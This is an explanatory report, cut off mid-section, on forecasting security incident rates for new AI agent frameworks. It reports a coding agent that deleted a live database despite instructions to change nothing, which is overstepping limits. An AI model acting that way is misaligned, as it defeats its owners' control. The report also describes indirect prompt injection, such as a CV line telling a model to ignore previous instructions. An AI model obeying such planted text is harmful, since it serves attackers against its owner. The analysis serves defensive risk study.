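# Forecasting security incident rates for newly released AI agent frameworks

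## What is being forecast

An AI agent framework is software that connects a language model to tools such as a command shell, files, a web browser or a messaging account, and carries out the actions the model chooses. People use these frameworks to answer email, write code, and manage calendars and servers. A framework usually holds the user's passwords and access keys for this work, so an attacker who takes control of it can do much of what the user can.

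A forecast of a framework's security incident rate is an estimate of how often attackers will succeed against the people who run it. Engineers have made similar forecasts for ordinary software for decades by fitting a curve to the failures found so far and extending it. In the 2000s, security researchers began to apply such curves to vulnerabilities. *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Ozment, 2007), adapting a definition from Ivan Krsul, defines a vulnerability as a mistake in the specification, development or configuration of software that lets its execution violate a security policy.

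This approach is harder to apply to a newly released agent framework. The framework has only a few weeks of history, nobody knows how many people run it, and some attacks target the model's behavior rather than the code.

### Inside an agent framework

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent built on a large language model (LLM): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The framework is everything around the model that makes the loop run. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the parts of OpenClaw, a well-known open-source personal assistant. Similar frameworks have close equivalents of these parts.

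The model often runs on another company's servers, and the framework sends it text and gets text back. A gateway receives messages from chat applications and controls who may talk to the agent. Tools are programs with a fixed set of arguments that do things like search the web, write a file or run a command. Memory, usually a handful of text files, carries facts from one session to the next. Plugins add abilities. Many are "skills", written instructions that the model reads and that owners often download from a public marketplace. A sandbox is an environment that limits what a command can reach. In OpenClaw, a command that runs outside the sandbox can access the owner's whole file system.

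Pirch and colleagues trace the request "Document the weather forecast for next week in a spreadsheet" through these parts. The gateway checks that the sender is on its list of permitted accounts. The runtime, the framework's central program, then assembles a prompt from the request, the recent conversation, relevant memories (here, where the user lives) and descriptions of the available tools and skills. The model outputs a structured request to call the weather tool. The runtime runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model. The model then outputs a request to write a file, and the runtime writes it. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or after a maximum number of steps, and the reply goes back through the gateway.

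Text from strangers can enter at nearly every stage. It can come from whoever controls the weather page, from the marketplace skill, or, if the agent is in a group chat, from any other member. Frameworks also condense old conversations into notes and may copy an attacker's sentence into them, so hostile text can stay in memory long after it first arrives. All of this text ends up in the same list of messages as the owner's request. Pirch and colleagues examined four frameworks and found that all of them mixed trusted and untrusted text in this way.

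Prompt injection exploits the mixture by placing text where a model will read it, so that the model follows an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, since the candidate never had access to the recruiter's system. The attack works because a model has no separate channels for data and instructions; it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. In a chatbot the damage may stop at a bad answer, but in an agent framework the model's output is what Suwansathit and colleagues call a control signal, so a sentence hidden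 in the weather page could lead to a command that mails out the owner's passwords.

### Four quantities under one name

"Incident rate" can refer to at least four things, and public discussion often slides from one to another.

Flaws present are the vulnerabilities in the code at a given moment, whether or not anyone has found them. Nobody can count these directly. Flaws reported are the ones that someone has found and disclosed, typically in an advisory, a published notice that may receive a number in the international CVE list. In Ozment's life cycle of a vulnerability, a flaw begins as unknown, may then be secret (its finder has told nobody and may be using it), and only later becomes disclosed and public, so reports miss some flaws. Counting reports can also overstate the number of flaws. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) collected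 358 issues labeled as security-related from OpenClaw's public repository and kept the 180 that described a concrete concern. They treat these 180 as reports of concerns and did not confirm that an attacker could use them.

Exploited flaws are the small share of reported flaws that attackers have used against real systems. Incidents are events in which the security of a deployed system was violated. One exploited flaw can cause a single incident or ten thousand, and an incident can occur without any catalogued vulnerability.

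A hypothetical framework, Tern, shows how much the four can differ. Its maintainers fix every reported flaw in the quarter the report arrives.

| Quarter | Flaws present at the end | Flaws reported | Flaws exploited | Incidents suffered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 150 | 60 | 1 | 30 |
| 3 | 200 | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 190 | 10 | 1 | 400 |

In the second quarter, a security firm audits Tern and reports dozens of flaws. Maintainers remove 60 flaws and new code adds 10, so the software improves even though the number of published reports rises sixfold. Attackers keep using one old flaw against owners who have not updated. In the third quarter, the auditors leave and a hasty rewrite adds 65 flaws, so reports fall even though the code has got worse. Attackers now exploit three flaws, but incidents drop because each flaw works only under an unusual setting. In the fourth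 quarter, the figures in the first three columns all fall. Then someone plants hidden instructions on a popular web page, hundreds of Tern agents follow them, and incidents jump to 400 without a new advisory.

A real observer would never see the first column and would see only part of the last. Catalogs of "incidents" also often mix the columns. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 487 public records of agent-related events and marked 184 in which a real party suffered a consequence. Only 2 of the 199 records that came from researchers or vendors responsibly disclosing a weakness involved such harm. Treating the full catalog as a count of incidents suffered would overstate the number by a factor of more than two and a half.

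### Attacks and accidents

Some agents cause damage without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues describe a July 2025 case in which a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Their registry lists 92 failures without an adversary, including failures of physical machines, and 87 of the 92 caused real harm.

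NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists the risks from hostile data and from deliberately backdoored models separately from the risk that an uncompromised model may threaten security by its own behavior, for instance by pursuing the wrong objective.

This forecast covers attacks, not accidents. Both depend on what work people give their agents and what permissions they grant, but attacks also depend on how many people are attempting them, how skilled they are and what they stand to gain. Pooling the two would mean fitting one curve to two different processes. Prompt injection counts as an attack, even though the agent itself takes the harmful step, because someone supplied the text that triggered the step.

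### Rates, intervals and calibration

A rate is a number of events per unit of something, such as two incidents a month. The simplest model that turns a rate into a forecast is the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. If λ is the expected number of events in a period, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

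With λ = 2 incidents a month, the chance of no incidents in a given month is about 14 percent. The chance is 27 percent for one incident, 27 percent for two, 18 percent for three and 9 percent for four. These add up to about 95 percent, so "between zero and four" is a 95 percent prediction interval, a range that should contain the future count 95 times in 100. A month with no incidents followed by a month with four is therefore no evidence that anything has changed. Over longer periods, the interval is narrower relative to the average. Over a year, the average is 24 incidents and a 95 percent interval runs from 15 to 34.

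Those figures apply only if the forecaster knows the rate. For a new framework, the forecaster has to estimate it from very little data. Four incidents in the first two months suggest a rate of two a month, but by the standard calculation, true rates from about 0.5 to 5 a month are compatible with that record. The interval for the third month also has to account for this uncertainty, which makes it much wider than zero to four.

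The assumption that incidents are independent is the other weak point. Suppose that incidents come in campaigns that each hit ten installations, and that a campaign starts on average once every five months. The average is still two incidents a month, but about 82 percent of months have none and 18 percent have ten or more. A Poisson process with the same average would produce ten or more incidents in fewer than one month in 20,000. Shared software and shared models make such campaigns plausible for agent frameworks.

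Calibration measures whether stated probabilities can be trusted. A forecaster who gives 80 percent intervals for many frameworks is well calibrated if about eight in ten of them contain the eventual incident count. A small sample is weak evidence of calibration. With ten such intervals, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still see six or fewer succeed about 12 percent of the time. Four or fewer would succeed less than 1 percent of the time, so that result would point to overconfidence. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful, because an interval from zero to a million will nearly always contain the count but is too wide to plan with.

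### The missing denominator

A count such as "two incidents a month" doesn't show how many people were exposed. If 10 of 1,000 installations suffer an incident in January and 40 of 20,000 do in February, the count quadruples, but the risk to each installation falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. In a 2015 column for USENIX, Dan Geer endorsed a similar argument about cybercrime in general, that counts of events per unit of time "will, and must, mislead".

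The choice of denominator depends on the question. Installations suit a maintainer who wants to know how many copies are at risk, and users suit an employer. Agent-hours, the time agents spend working, are the closest measure of exposure, because an assistant that reads mail all day processes far more hostile text than one used once a week.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of reported incidents combines the true frequency of harm per unit of exposure, the scale of deployment and people's readiness to notice and report harm. The count alone cannot separate them. Exposure can be measured for self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report collisions and also records the miles they drive autonomously. For deepfake software, the researchers had no such record and had to use GitHub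 stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site give to projects they like.

New open-source frameworks resemble the deepfake case. Anyone can download, copy and run the code without registering, so there are no sales records. Stars are a poor substitute, because giving one takes a single click and doesn't require installing anything. Internet scans are better, but they detect only some installations. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports growth from about 1,000 visible installations to 21,639 in under a week at the end of January 2026. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, written for the security company Bitsight, reports more than 30,000 distinct installations between January 27 and February 8. The second figure includes every installation seen on any day in that period, even those that soon disappeared, so the two figures measure different things.

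Both scans also miss every copy that runs privately on a laptop or behind a protected connection, which is how the project's documentation recommends running it. The scans therefore count only the less cautious users, who are a poor sample for estimating everyone's risk. With exposure growing twentyfold in a week, even an accurate denominator would quickly be out of date. For these reasons, Kumar and colleagues decline to compute any failure rate from their registry.

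### Who would use a forecast, and how far ahead

Maintainers mostly need to know how many reports will arrive in the coming weeks and months, so they can reserve people to write and test fixes. Ozment lists reserving staff and planning a regular schedule of security releases among the main uses of vulnerability models. The number of reported flaws is the right quantity for maintainers, and the lack of a denominator hardly matters.

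Security teams inside companies need forecasts over a shorter horizon, from days to a few months, and care most about which flaws attackers will exploit and how soon. Adopters choosing between frameworks want to compare the risk of incidents over perhaps the first year, which is harder to forecast. Ozment once proposed using vulnerability models to compare the security of two products, but by 2007 he called his own proposal premature.

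Insurers have the most demanding requirement, because they typically write policies for a year and must price the incidents suffered, including what each one costs. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report whose lead author works for an AI insurance firm, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) find that insurers carry most of this risk today without pricing it, in policies written for other purposes. Trout and colleagues doubt that past losses can guide pricing, since the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, which would be an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. They propose using security test results as a pricing input instead, alongside a shared database of incidents. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models insurance for autonomous agents, assumes the size of losses from scenarios because systematic claim histories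 do not yet exist.

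## The models and what they assume

When a product has only a short record of reported vulnerabilities, very different curves can fit the same few points, so the forecast depends largely on which curve the forecaster chooses. Each curve assumes a reason why reports speed up or slow down, and that reason may not apply to the product.

### From software failures to vulnerabilities

Since the 1970s, engineers have used reliability growth models to decide how much testing a program needs. A reliability growth model is a formula for how a program's failure rate falls as people find and fix its faults. It assumes that faults cause failures, so removing a fault makes failures rarer. An engineer can use the dates of failures during testing to estimate how many faults remain and how much more testing the program needs to reach a reliability target.

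Most vulnerabilities are faults too, so security researchers applied reliability growth models to them. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea*, examined whether searching for and publishing vulnerabilities reduces the harm from intrusions. The answer depends partly on how likely an attacker is to find the same flaw independently, which in turn depends on how many flaws the product contains. Nobody can count the flaws, but a growth model can estimate the total from how the rate of reports declines. Rescorla concentrated on models with a falling rate because only they imply a finite total.

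In *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process* (2005), Alhazmi and Malaiya put five formulas for the cumulative number of vulnerabilities reported in a product over time into a common form and compared them on the same data. They called these formulas vulnerability discovery models. They also noted that a company controls its ordinary testing, but outsiders find many of the vulnerabilities, and their effort can rise and fall with the product's popularity.

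Reliability engineers count failures, but the equivalent in security isn't obvious. According to Ozment's doctoral dissertation, *Vulnerability Discovery & Software Security* (2007), Gopalakrishna and Spafford chose to count intrusions, because an intrusion is when the system fails its user. Ozment preferred to count detections of vulnerabilities, because a detection lets the developer fix something, while an intrusion may not reveal a new flaw. The models described here count detections and, in practice, only those that become public, so they forecast reported flaws. Forecasting incidents would need a further step.

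### Five curves in calendar time

In the formulas below, t is the time since release, usually in months, and y is the total number of vulnerabilities reported by then.

The linear model has reports arriving at a constant rate A:

y = At + B

Researchers often use a constant discovery rate as a baseline for judging more complicated models. In the lecture slides *Vulnerability Discovery Models*, Malaiya gives a reason this assumption might also be right. If new code adds flaws as fast as people find old ones, the pool of undiscovered flaws stays the same size. If the product's market share is also steady, the number of people searching for flaws stays the same too.

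Goel and Okumoto published the exponential model in 1979 for ordinary faults, and Rescorla applied it to vulnerabilities. It assumes that the discovery rate is proportional to the number of flaws still hidden. If N is the number of flaws at release, H the number still hidden and λ a constant, then

dH/dt = −λH

The solution is H = Ne^(−λt), so the number found is

y = N(1 − e^(−λt))

The curve is steepest at release and flattens toward the ceiling N. With N = 160 and λ = 0.048 a month, people find a quarter of the remaining flaws every six months: 40 in the first half-year, 30 in the next and about 22 in the one after. This decline, called depletion, happens because the stock of vulnerabilities is finite and gets used up. The model assumes that every hidden flaw has the same chance of being found in the next month, however long it has been there.

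Rescorla also fitted a straight line to the number of reports in each quarter, as a simple test for a trend. A rate of At + B adds up to a quadratic total:

y = At²/2 + Bt

Some papers call this Rescorla's linear model because the rate is linear. It isn't based on a theory of discovery. Reports accelerate forever if A is positive, and if A is negative, the rate eventually drops below zero and the cumulative total shrinks, which is impossible.

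Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model dates from 1984:

y = β₀ ln(1 + β₁t)

The logarithmic model assumes that each discovery lowers the discovery rate by the same percentage, so the rate never reaches zero and the total number of discoveries has no ceiling. In the exponential model, each discovery lowers the rate by the same amount, so it eventually reaches zero. Alhazmi and Malaiya note that the two models can give similar forecasts in the short term and very different ones later.

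Anderson's thermodynamic model began as a theory of software reliability by Brady, Anderson and Ball in 1999. They argued that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns, because testers remove the most obvious bugs first. By an analogy with thermodynamics, the chance that a test exposes a flaw after t tests is at most k/t, where k is a constant. Ross Anderson later applied this to vulnerabilities, treating the upper limit as the actual value. With a factor γ for the lower failure rate that users see compared with professional testers, the discovery rate is k/(γt), which adds up to

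y = (k/γ) ln(Ct)

Under this formula, the discovery rate halves each time the total time spent doubles. The formula is undefined at t = 0 and gives a negative count until t reaches 1/C.

The choice of formula matters a lot. Suppose a product has 40 reported vulnerabilities by month 6 and 70 by month 12. Each of the five formulas has two adjustable constants, so each can fit both points exactly.

| Model | Total at month 24 | Total at month 36 |
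|---|---|---|
| Linear | 130 | 190 |
| Musa-Okumoto logarithmic | 114 | 146 |
| Exponential | 109 | 132 |
| Anderson thermodynamic | 100 | 118 |
| Rescorla quadratic | 100 | 90 |

After two years of extrapolation, the highest forecast is more than twice the lowest. The quadratic curve can be ruled out because it peaks at month 27 and then falls, which a cumulative total cannot do. The first year's two totals give no reason to prefer any of the other four curves.

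### The logistic model

None of these curves can start slowly, speed up and then level off. Alhazmi and Malaiya designed their own model to do so, on the view that interest in an operating system grows after release, peaks, and fades when a newer version appears. Their equation is

dy/dt = Ay(B − y)

B is the number of vulnerabilities that people will eventually report, and the constant A sets the pace of reporting. The factor B − y shrinks as fewer vulnerabilities remain to be reported, as in the exponential model. The factor y grows over time and represents the growing share of computers that have the product installed.

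To solve the equation, move everything that contains y to the left side and split the fraction:

(1/B) [1/y + 1/(B − y)] dy = A dt

Integrating both sides gives

ln[y/(B − y)] = ABt + constant

The ratio of reported to unreported vulnerabilities therefore grows exponentially. Solving for y, with the constant written in terms of a new number C, gives

y = B / (BCe^(−ABt) + 1)

At release the formula gives y = B/(BC + 1), so C sets the starting count. That count can't be zero, because the discovery rate would then also be zero and the count would never rise.

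The resulting S-shape has three phases, which Malaiya explains by the size of the installed base. At first, few people use the product, so finding a flaw in it brings little reward, and researchers are still learning how it works. Once the installed base is large and either growing or stable, the rewards attract more researchers, and reports arrive at a roughly steady rate. Finally, users move to a newer product, researchers follow them, and fewer flaws remain to be found, so the curve flattens.

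Nguyen and Massacci (2013), in *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, fitted this curve to the first 30 months of reports on Firefox 3.0. They published rounded coefficients of A = 0.001, B = 183 and C = 0.078, so BC is 14.27 and AB is 0.183. At month 12, e^(−0.183 × 12) is 0.111, and the total is 183 / (14.27 × 0.111 + 1), or about 71. At month 30 the same calculation gives about 173, ten short of the ceiling. The curve starts at 12 vulnerabilities and is steepest between months 14 and 15, when about eight reports arrive each month. The nearly straight middle phase runs roughly from month 7 to month 22.

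These figures illustrate the formula but don't precisely reproduce the original fit. Any value of A from 0.0005 to 0.0015 rounds to 0.001, and over those values the total at month 12 ranges from about 32 to about 120.

The equation contains no measurement of users or searchers and uses the count y as a proxy for both. Alhazmi and Malaiya attribute the final flattening to both reduced attention and a smaller pool of remaining flaws. A forecaster who sees reports level off can't tell from the curve which of these happened. Reports should stay low if the flaws have run out, but they could surge if researchers merely lost interest and someone starts looking again.

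Early data also give a poor estimate of the ceiling. In the made-up record of 40 reports by month 6 and 70 by month 12, logistic curves with ceilings of 90 and 200 both pass through the two points. The curves differ by fewer than three reports at month 9, but by month 24 the first has reached 89 and the second 143. Alhazmi and Malaiya suggest estimating the ceiling, B, beforehand from the size of the code and the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines in similar software. The comparison software has to be very similar, because Malaiya's slides list 0.0031 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines for Windows 95 and 0.423 for the Apache web server. No agent framework is old enough to have a complete history for comparison.

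Alhazmi and Malaiya acknowledge that strong publicity before release can make the slow learning phase insignificant. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) reports that the time from release to the first discovered vulnerability depends mainly on how familiar people are with the system, and that reused code raises the discovery rate. A framework that is built from well-known open-source parts and becomes famous within days of release may therefore have almost no learning phase.

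Two other formulas allow more flexibility at the start. Joh's Weibull model is

y = γ(1 − e^(−(t/β)^α))

Here γ is the ceiling, β stretches the time scale and α controls the shape. When α is 1, this is the exponential model. When α is larger, discoveries speed up before they slow down, and the rise need not mirror the fall as it must in the logistic. The folded model, from Younis, Joh and Malaiya, is

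y = (γ/2) [erf((t − τ)/√(2σ)) + erf((t + τ)/√(2σ))]

The error function, erf, gives areas under a bell curve. The model assumes that the monthly number of discoveries follows a bell curve with its peak near month τ and a width set by σ. It reflects the part of the curve that would fall before release and adds it to the months after. If τ is zero, discoveries peak on release day and then decline, with no learning phase. That could suit a heavily publicized framework, but the folded model has three constants, like the logistic and the Weibull, and a few weeks of reports aren't enough to estimate them precisely.

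### Search effort in place of calendar time

All these formulas use calendar time, so a month in which a hundred experts examine a product counts the same as a month in which nobody does. *Quantifying Cross-Release Vulnerability Discovery in Software* distinguishes these time-based models from effort-based models, which replace calendar time with a measure of testing or use, and from multivariate models.

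Alhazmi and Malaiya's effort-based model measures use. For each month, it multiplies the number of internet users by the product's market share, and it adds the results to get a running total of user-months, E. The exponential formula then becomes

y = N(1 − e^(−λE))

For Windows 98, Malaiya gives N = 37 and λ = 0.000505 per million user-months. The formula gives a total of about 15 vulnerabilities after a billion user-months and 34 after five billion. If the number of users doubles, user-months accumulate twice as fast.

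Ozment objects that nobody has shown usage to be a good proxy for search effort. Most users never look for vulnerabilities, and the share who do may change. Researchers may also pick targets because their community uses them or because they are in the news. For a new agent framework, nobody knows the number of users, so the calculation can't be done even if usage is a good proxy.

A covariate model instead uses direct records of the testing work. A covariate is a measured quantity that may help explain an outcome, here the time spent on each kind of testing. In 2022 Sorrentino, Silva and colleagues, in *Covariate Software Vulnerability Discovery Model to Support Cybersecurity Test & Evaluation*, created their own data because they could find no suitable public set. They attacked Juice Shop, a practice web store deliberately built with flaws, in eight sessions of about five hours each, and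 found 43 vulnerabilities. For each session they recorded the seconds attributable to an automated scanner called ZAP, to Burp Suite, a tool for intercepting and altering web requests, and to manual inspection. The second session had 881 recorded seconds and 12 vulnerabilities, and the fifth had 51 seconds and 3 vulnerabilities.

The model starts with a baseline chance h that a flaw still hidden at the start of a session will turn up during it. Effort changes this chance to

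1 − (1 − h)^g, where g = e^(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃)

The three x values are the seconds spent on each activity, and the β values, estimated from the data, show how much each activity helps. If h is 10 percent and the effort in a session makes g equal to 3, the chance of finding a given flaw rises to 27 percent, the same as over three baseline sessions. Multiplying this by the chance that all earlier sessions missed the flaw gives the probability of first finding it in this one. The expected total is the sum of these probabilities across sessions, multiplied by ω, the number of flaws that unlimited testing would find.

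Sorrentino and colleagues fitted eight versions of the covariate model, with different formulas for h, to the first seven sessions and predicted the total number of vulnerabilities after the eighth. The best version missed by about 0.3 vulnerabilities. The logistic model missed by 2.4 when each session counted as five hours and by 1.3 when time was measured in recorded seconds, so much of its disadvantage came from how time was measured. Five of the eight covariate versions did worse than the logistic model with recorded seconds, and one of those, with an error of 3.0, also did worse than the logistic model with five-hour sessions.

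Sorrentino and colleagues conclude that covariate models predict substantially better, but one held-out session is weak evidence. The two most accurate versions have five and six adjustable constants for seven sessions of data. The effort records also depend partly on the results. For manual inspection, the testers timed themselves retracing the route to a flaw they had already found, so sessions with more discoveries tended to have more recorded time. The prediction for the last session also used the effort actually recorded in it, whereas a real forecaster would have to predict that effort first.

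No one keeps such records for outsiders who examine an agent framework. One of the models that Sorrentino and colleagues review uses a rougher measure, the number of people reporting vulnerabilities in each period. Where advisories credit the finder, a forecaster could count those names, but the count would leave out everyone who searched and found nothing.

### Ozment's critique

In 2007 Ozment called most work on vulnerability discovery models "theoretically unsound". He objected that researchers had applied models built for controlled testing to public databases without checking whether the models' assumptions still held. He suggested remedies for several of the problems he raised and did not reject the models altogether.

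The models assume that discoveries are independent, meaning that finding one flaw doesn't change the chance of finding another soon afterward. Ozment points out that programmers repeat their mistakes, so a researcher who finds a buffer that is one byte too small has good reason to look for the same error elsewhere. Reports can also spike when the research community learns of a new class of flaw, as happened with integer overflows.

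Gopalakrishna and Spafford tested whether successive vulnerabilities were independent in five server programs. In about a third of cases, two successive vulnerabilities in a product were of the same type. This is weak evidence of dependence, because half of all the vulnerabilities were of a single type and chance alone would make at least a quarter of the pairs match. They also used a runs test, which checks whether flaws of one type are scattered randomly through the sequence. Of 40 combinations of product and flaw type, 24 showed dependence, 8 looked independent and 8 were unclear. Ozment ran the same kind of test on eight years of vulnerabilities in the OpenBSD operating system, after merging discoveries that were obviously linked. Under his own classification, six types of flaw still showed dependence, where chance would produce about one.

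Rescorla had stated the assumption openly and thought it approximately correct, since different researchers probe different parts of a program. Ozment's remedy is to count "detection events", each of which can cover several linked vulnerabilities. None of seven reliability models fitted the original OpenBSD data, but two fitted after 32 linked vulnerabilities were merged into 14 events. Those two had failed on an earlier version of the data with seven fewer events, so the improvement may not be reliable.

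The assumption that reports arrive independently probably doesn't hold for a new agent framework. Someone who finds that the connection to one chat application fails to check the sender will naturally try the other connections. Forecasters can group the resulting advisories by finder and cause, but they should also widen their intervals. If 60 reports are expected and arrive independently, a 95 percent interval runs from roughly 45 to 75. If they arrive in batches of four, it runs from roughly 30 to 90.

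The models assume that search effort is either constant or measured. Ozment illustrates the difficulty of measuring it with two researchers, Jack and Jill, who find a vulnerability after searching together for a week. They have spent two person-weeks, a figure that would need further correction if Jack were a novice and Jill an expert. Ozment knew of no database that recorded such details and thought the problem was unlikely to be solved. He concluded that a model can describe discovery only under the search conditions of the period it covers, and that nobody should rely on it once those conditions change.

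Alhazmi and Malaiya accept that the exponential, logarithmic, thermodynamic and quadratic models assume stable effort, but argue that the logistic model allows for changing effort implicitly and their user-month model does so explicitly. An older reliability model by Schneidewind also partly addresses the problem by basing its estimates on recent data, because the detection rate may have changed. None of these approaches makes a forecast reliable for a framework whose visible installations grow twentyfold in a week, as Censys observed with OpenClaw. AI tools that search for flaws can also raise effort suddenly without any change in the number of people involved.

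**Unchanging code.** The number of remaining flaws can be treated as finite and shrinking only if code changes add no new ones. Ozment criticizes studies that pooled two major versions of a web server and studies that separated them but ignored the updates within each. Some flaws in such data may not have existed when the record began.

One remedy is to model each release separately. Nguyen and Massacci did this for browsers, because 30 percent or more of the code in a Firefox version can differ from the previous version. Another is to establish when each flaw entered the code, as Ozment did by hand for OpenBSD. Kim, Malaiya and Ray combined the discovery curves of successive versions and adjusted for shared code, which was about 20 percent between two Apache versions and 84 percent between two versions of the database program MySQL. The Brooks and Motley reliability model assumes that fixes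 introduce new faults at a fixed rate.

These remedies need a longer record than a young framework has. Nguyen and Massacci begin fitting only when a release is six months old, and a framework may issue many releases in that time. Pooling those releases brings back the original problem. An agent framework's behavior can also change without any new code in the framework, because the company that runs the language model may replace that model with one that responds differently to hostile text.

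Reliability models assume a representative operating environment, meaning that the conditions that produced the data resemble those of later use. Ordinary testing imitates ordinary users, but attackers deliberately enter data that no ordinary user would. Ozment cites an argument by Kitchenham and Linkman that faults are most common in rarely used operations, because developers think about and test them less. A model fitted to pre-release test data may therefore miss many of the faults that outsiders find afterward.

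Ozment's dissertation also gives the best defense of the models on this point. He argues that use over a long period and across many real environments can be said to include every possible input. This justifies fitting the models to data from after release, though vulnerabilities may come to light more slowly than ordinary faults. He treats a new search technique as an expansion of the environment. A framework that is a few weeks old has not been in use for as long as this defense requires. Its possible inputs include any text on any page or in any message, and each owner connects it to a different set of tools and accounts.

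**A clear definition of a vulnerability.** Ozment's definition treats each instance of a mistake as a separate vulnerability, so a faulty line copied into a second file counts as two. Public databases are less consistent, with some entries describing one instance and others a group found together. Nguyen and Massacci cite a memory flaw in Firefox 13 that appears as one advisory from Mozilla, three entries in Mozilla's bug tracker and three in the US National Vulnerability Database. A forecast of "vulnerabilities" could be off by a factor of three because the forecaster and the user count differently.

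Nguyen and Massacci responded by building up to five data sets for each browser release, each with its own counting rule, and running the models on all of them. A forecaster can do much the same for an agent framework by fixing a rule in advance, such as one count per published advisory. Of the five assumptions, a new framework can come closest to meeting this one, at least for flaws in its code.

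Prompt injection vulnerabilities are harder to count than conventional bugs such as buffer overflows. If two differently worded messages both trick an agent into sending out a password, it isn't clear whether they reveal one vulnerability or two. Fixing them is also different, because a developer who blocks one wording leaves countless others. Any curve with a ceiling assumes there is a finite number of vulnerabilities to find, which may not be true of prompt injection.

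## Operating systems: fitting the models to long histories

Vulnerability discovery models need long records, and in the early 2000s operating systems had some of the longest. Researchers could track dozens of reported vulnerabilities in a single version for years. They disagreed about whether reports of old flaws become rarer with time, partly because they dated and counted the flaws differently.

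### No clear decline

Rescorla took his data from ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities that later became the US National Vulnerability Database. He chose one version each of four operating systems and counted the vulnerabilities reported in each quarter after release. Windows NT 4.0 had 111 reports, Solaris 2.5.1 had 106 and FreeBSD 4.0 had 39. He tried fitting a straight line and the exponential model to each, and found no statistically significant decline. The exponential fit failed for Windows NT. The fourth system in his 2004 workshop paper, Red Hat Linux 7.0, showed no significant decline either. In a 2005 revision he replaced it with Red Hat 6.2, whose reports did decline.

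Rescorla found little sign of a decline, even though errors in the index should have made one easier to find. People who report a flaw often test only recent versions, so an old flaw can look new, and older versions can seem to lack flaws they contain.

That doesn't show that the rate was constant. For Solaris, the fitted line fell by 0.07 reports per quarter each quarter, with a standard error of 0.05. A 95 percent range around that slope includes a slight rise, but also a fall from about six reports a quarter to one or two over seven years, which would be a large improvement.

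Rescorla also sorted 1,391 flaws from many programs by the year they entered the code. Of the four years he tested, only 1999 showed a significant decline in the rate of discovery. When he pooled all the flaws, which he knew would exaggerate any decline, he estimated that half would be found in about two and a half years.

He used these results to question the value of looking for holes at all. Publishing a flaw has a cost, because attackers read the announcement and attack people who haven't installed the fix. Call that cost C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability p. There is then a period of secret attacks, costing C_priv, before the flaw becomes public anyway. Publishing reduces the expected harm only if

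p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret attacks do a fifth as much damage as public ones, p has to exceed 83 percent. If reports do not decline, the pool of flaws is effectively unlimited, and the chance that an attacker finds any particular flaw is close to zero. Rescorla calculated that even with the slow decline in the pooled data, publishing brings no net benefit if future harm counts for somewhat less than present harm.

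In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment disputed that the chance of rediscovery is near zero. Among 182 vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2004 for which Microsoft credited a finder, at least two people had independently reported 14 (7.7 percent) while Microsoft was still working on a fix. The chance over a flaw's whole life must be higher, but these figures don't establish whether it is close to the level that Rescorla's inequality requires.

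### Dating flaws in OpenBSD

Ozment also set out to collect better data. He chose OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers emphasize security and publish every change to the source code. He traced each flaw through those changes to find when it entered the code and when someone fixed it.

His first record covered the 30 months after the release of version 2.2 in December 1997 and contained 39 flaws that were already in that version. Two of ten models fitted acceptably. One estimated that the version had started with about 50 flaws, and the other estimated 43, with an upper 95 percent limit of 57.

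*Software Security Growth Modeling* (Ozment, 2005) extended the record to 54 months and added two more databases. The longer record contained 68 separate discoveries, more than either model's estimated total and more than the upper limit. The extra databases may account for some of the excess. However, 15 of the discoveries came between January 2001 and May 2002, and in mid-2000 the two models had estimated about 4 and 11 remaining flaws. Ozment later added a note to the earlier paper saying that depletion starts later and proceeds more slowly than he had predicted.

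The count of 68 depends on how flaws are grouped. OpenBSD includes programs that outsiders maintain, such as the mail server sendmail, and those outsiders often release one patch for several previously secret flaws. One person may also report several linked flaws together. There were 79 flaws when counted separately, with a median gap of 7 days between them. Grouping them into 68 discoveries raised the median gap to 13.5 days.

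Ozment applied seven reliability models to both versions of the data. Each model failed at least one of four acceptance tests on the 79 flaws, but three passed all four on the 68 discoveries. Grouping related flaws matters because the models assume that discoveries are independent. If someone finds five related flaws in an afternoon, a model counts them as five separate discoveries, overestimates the discovery rate, and predicts too short a time until the next one.

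Grouping leaves fewer flaws in the data, which can make a system look closer to running out of them than it is. Ozment admitted that "data filtering, regardless of the theoretical justification, is always suspect".

### Checking calibration with the u-plot

One of the four acceptance tests was the u-plot, which checks whether a model's predictions of the next discovery are calibrated. For each discovery, the analyst fits the model only to the earlier gaps between discoveries and obtains a probability distribution for the next gap. The analyst then calculates u, the probability that the model gave to a gap no longer than the actual one.

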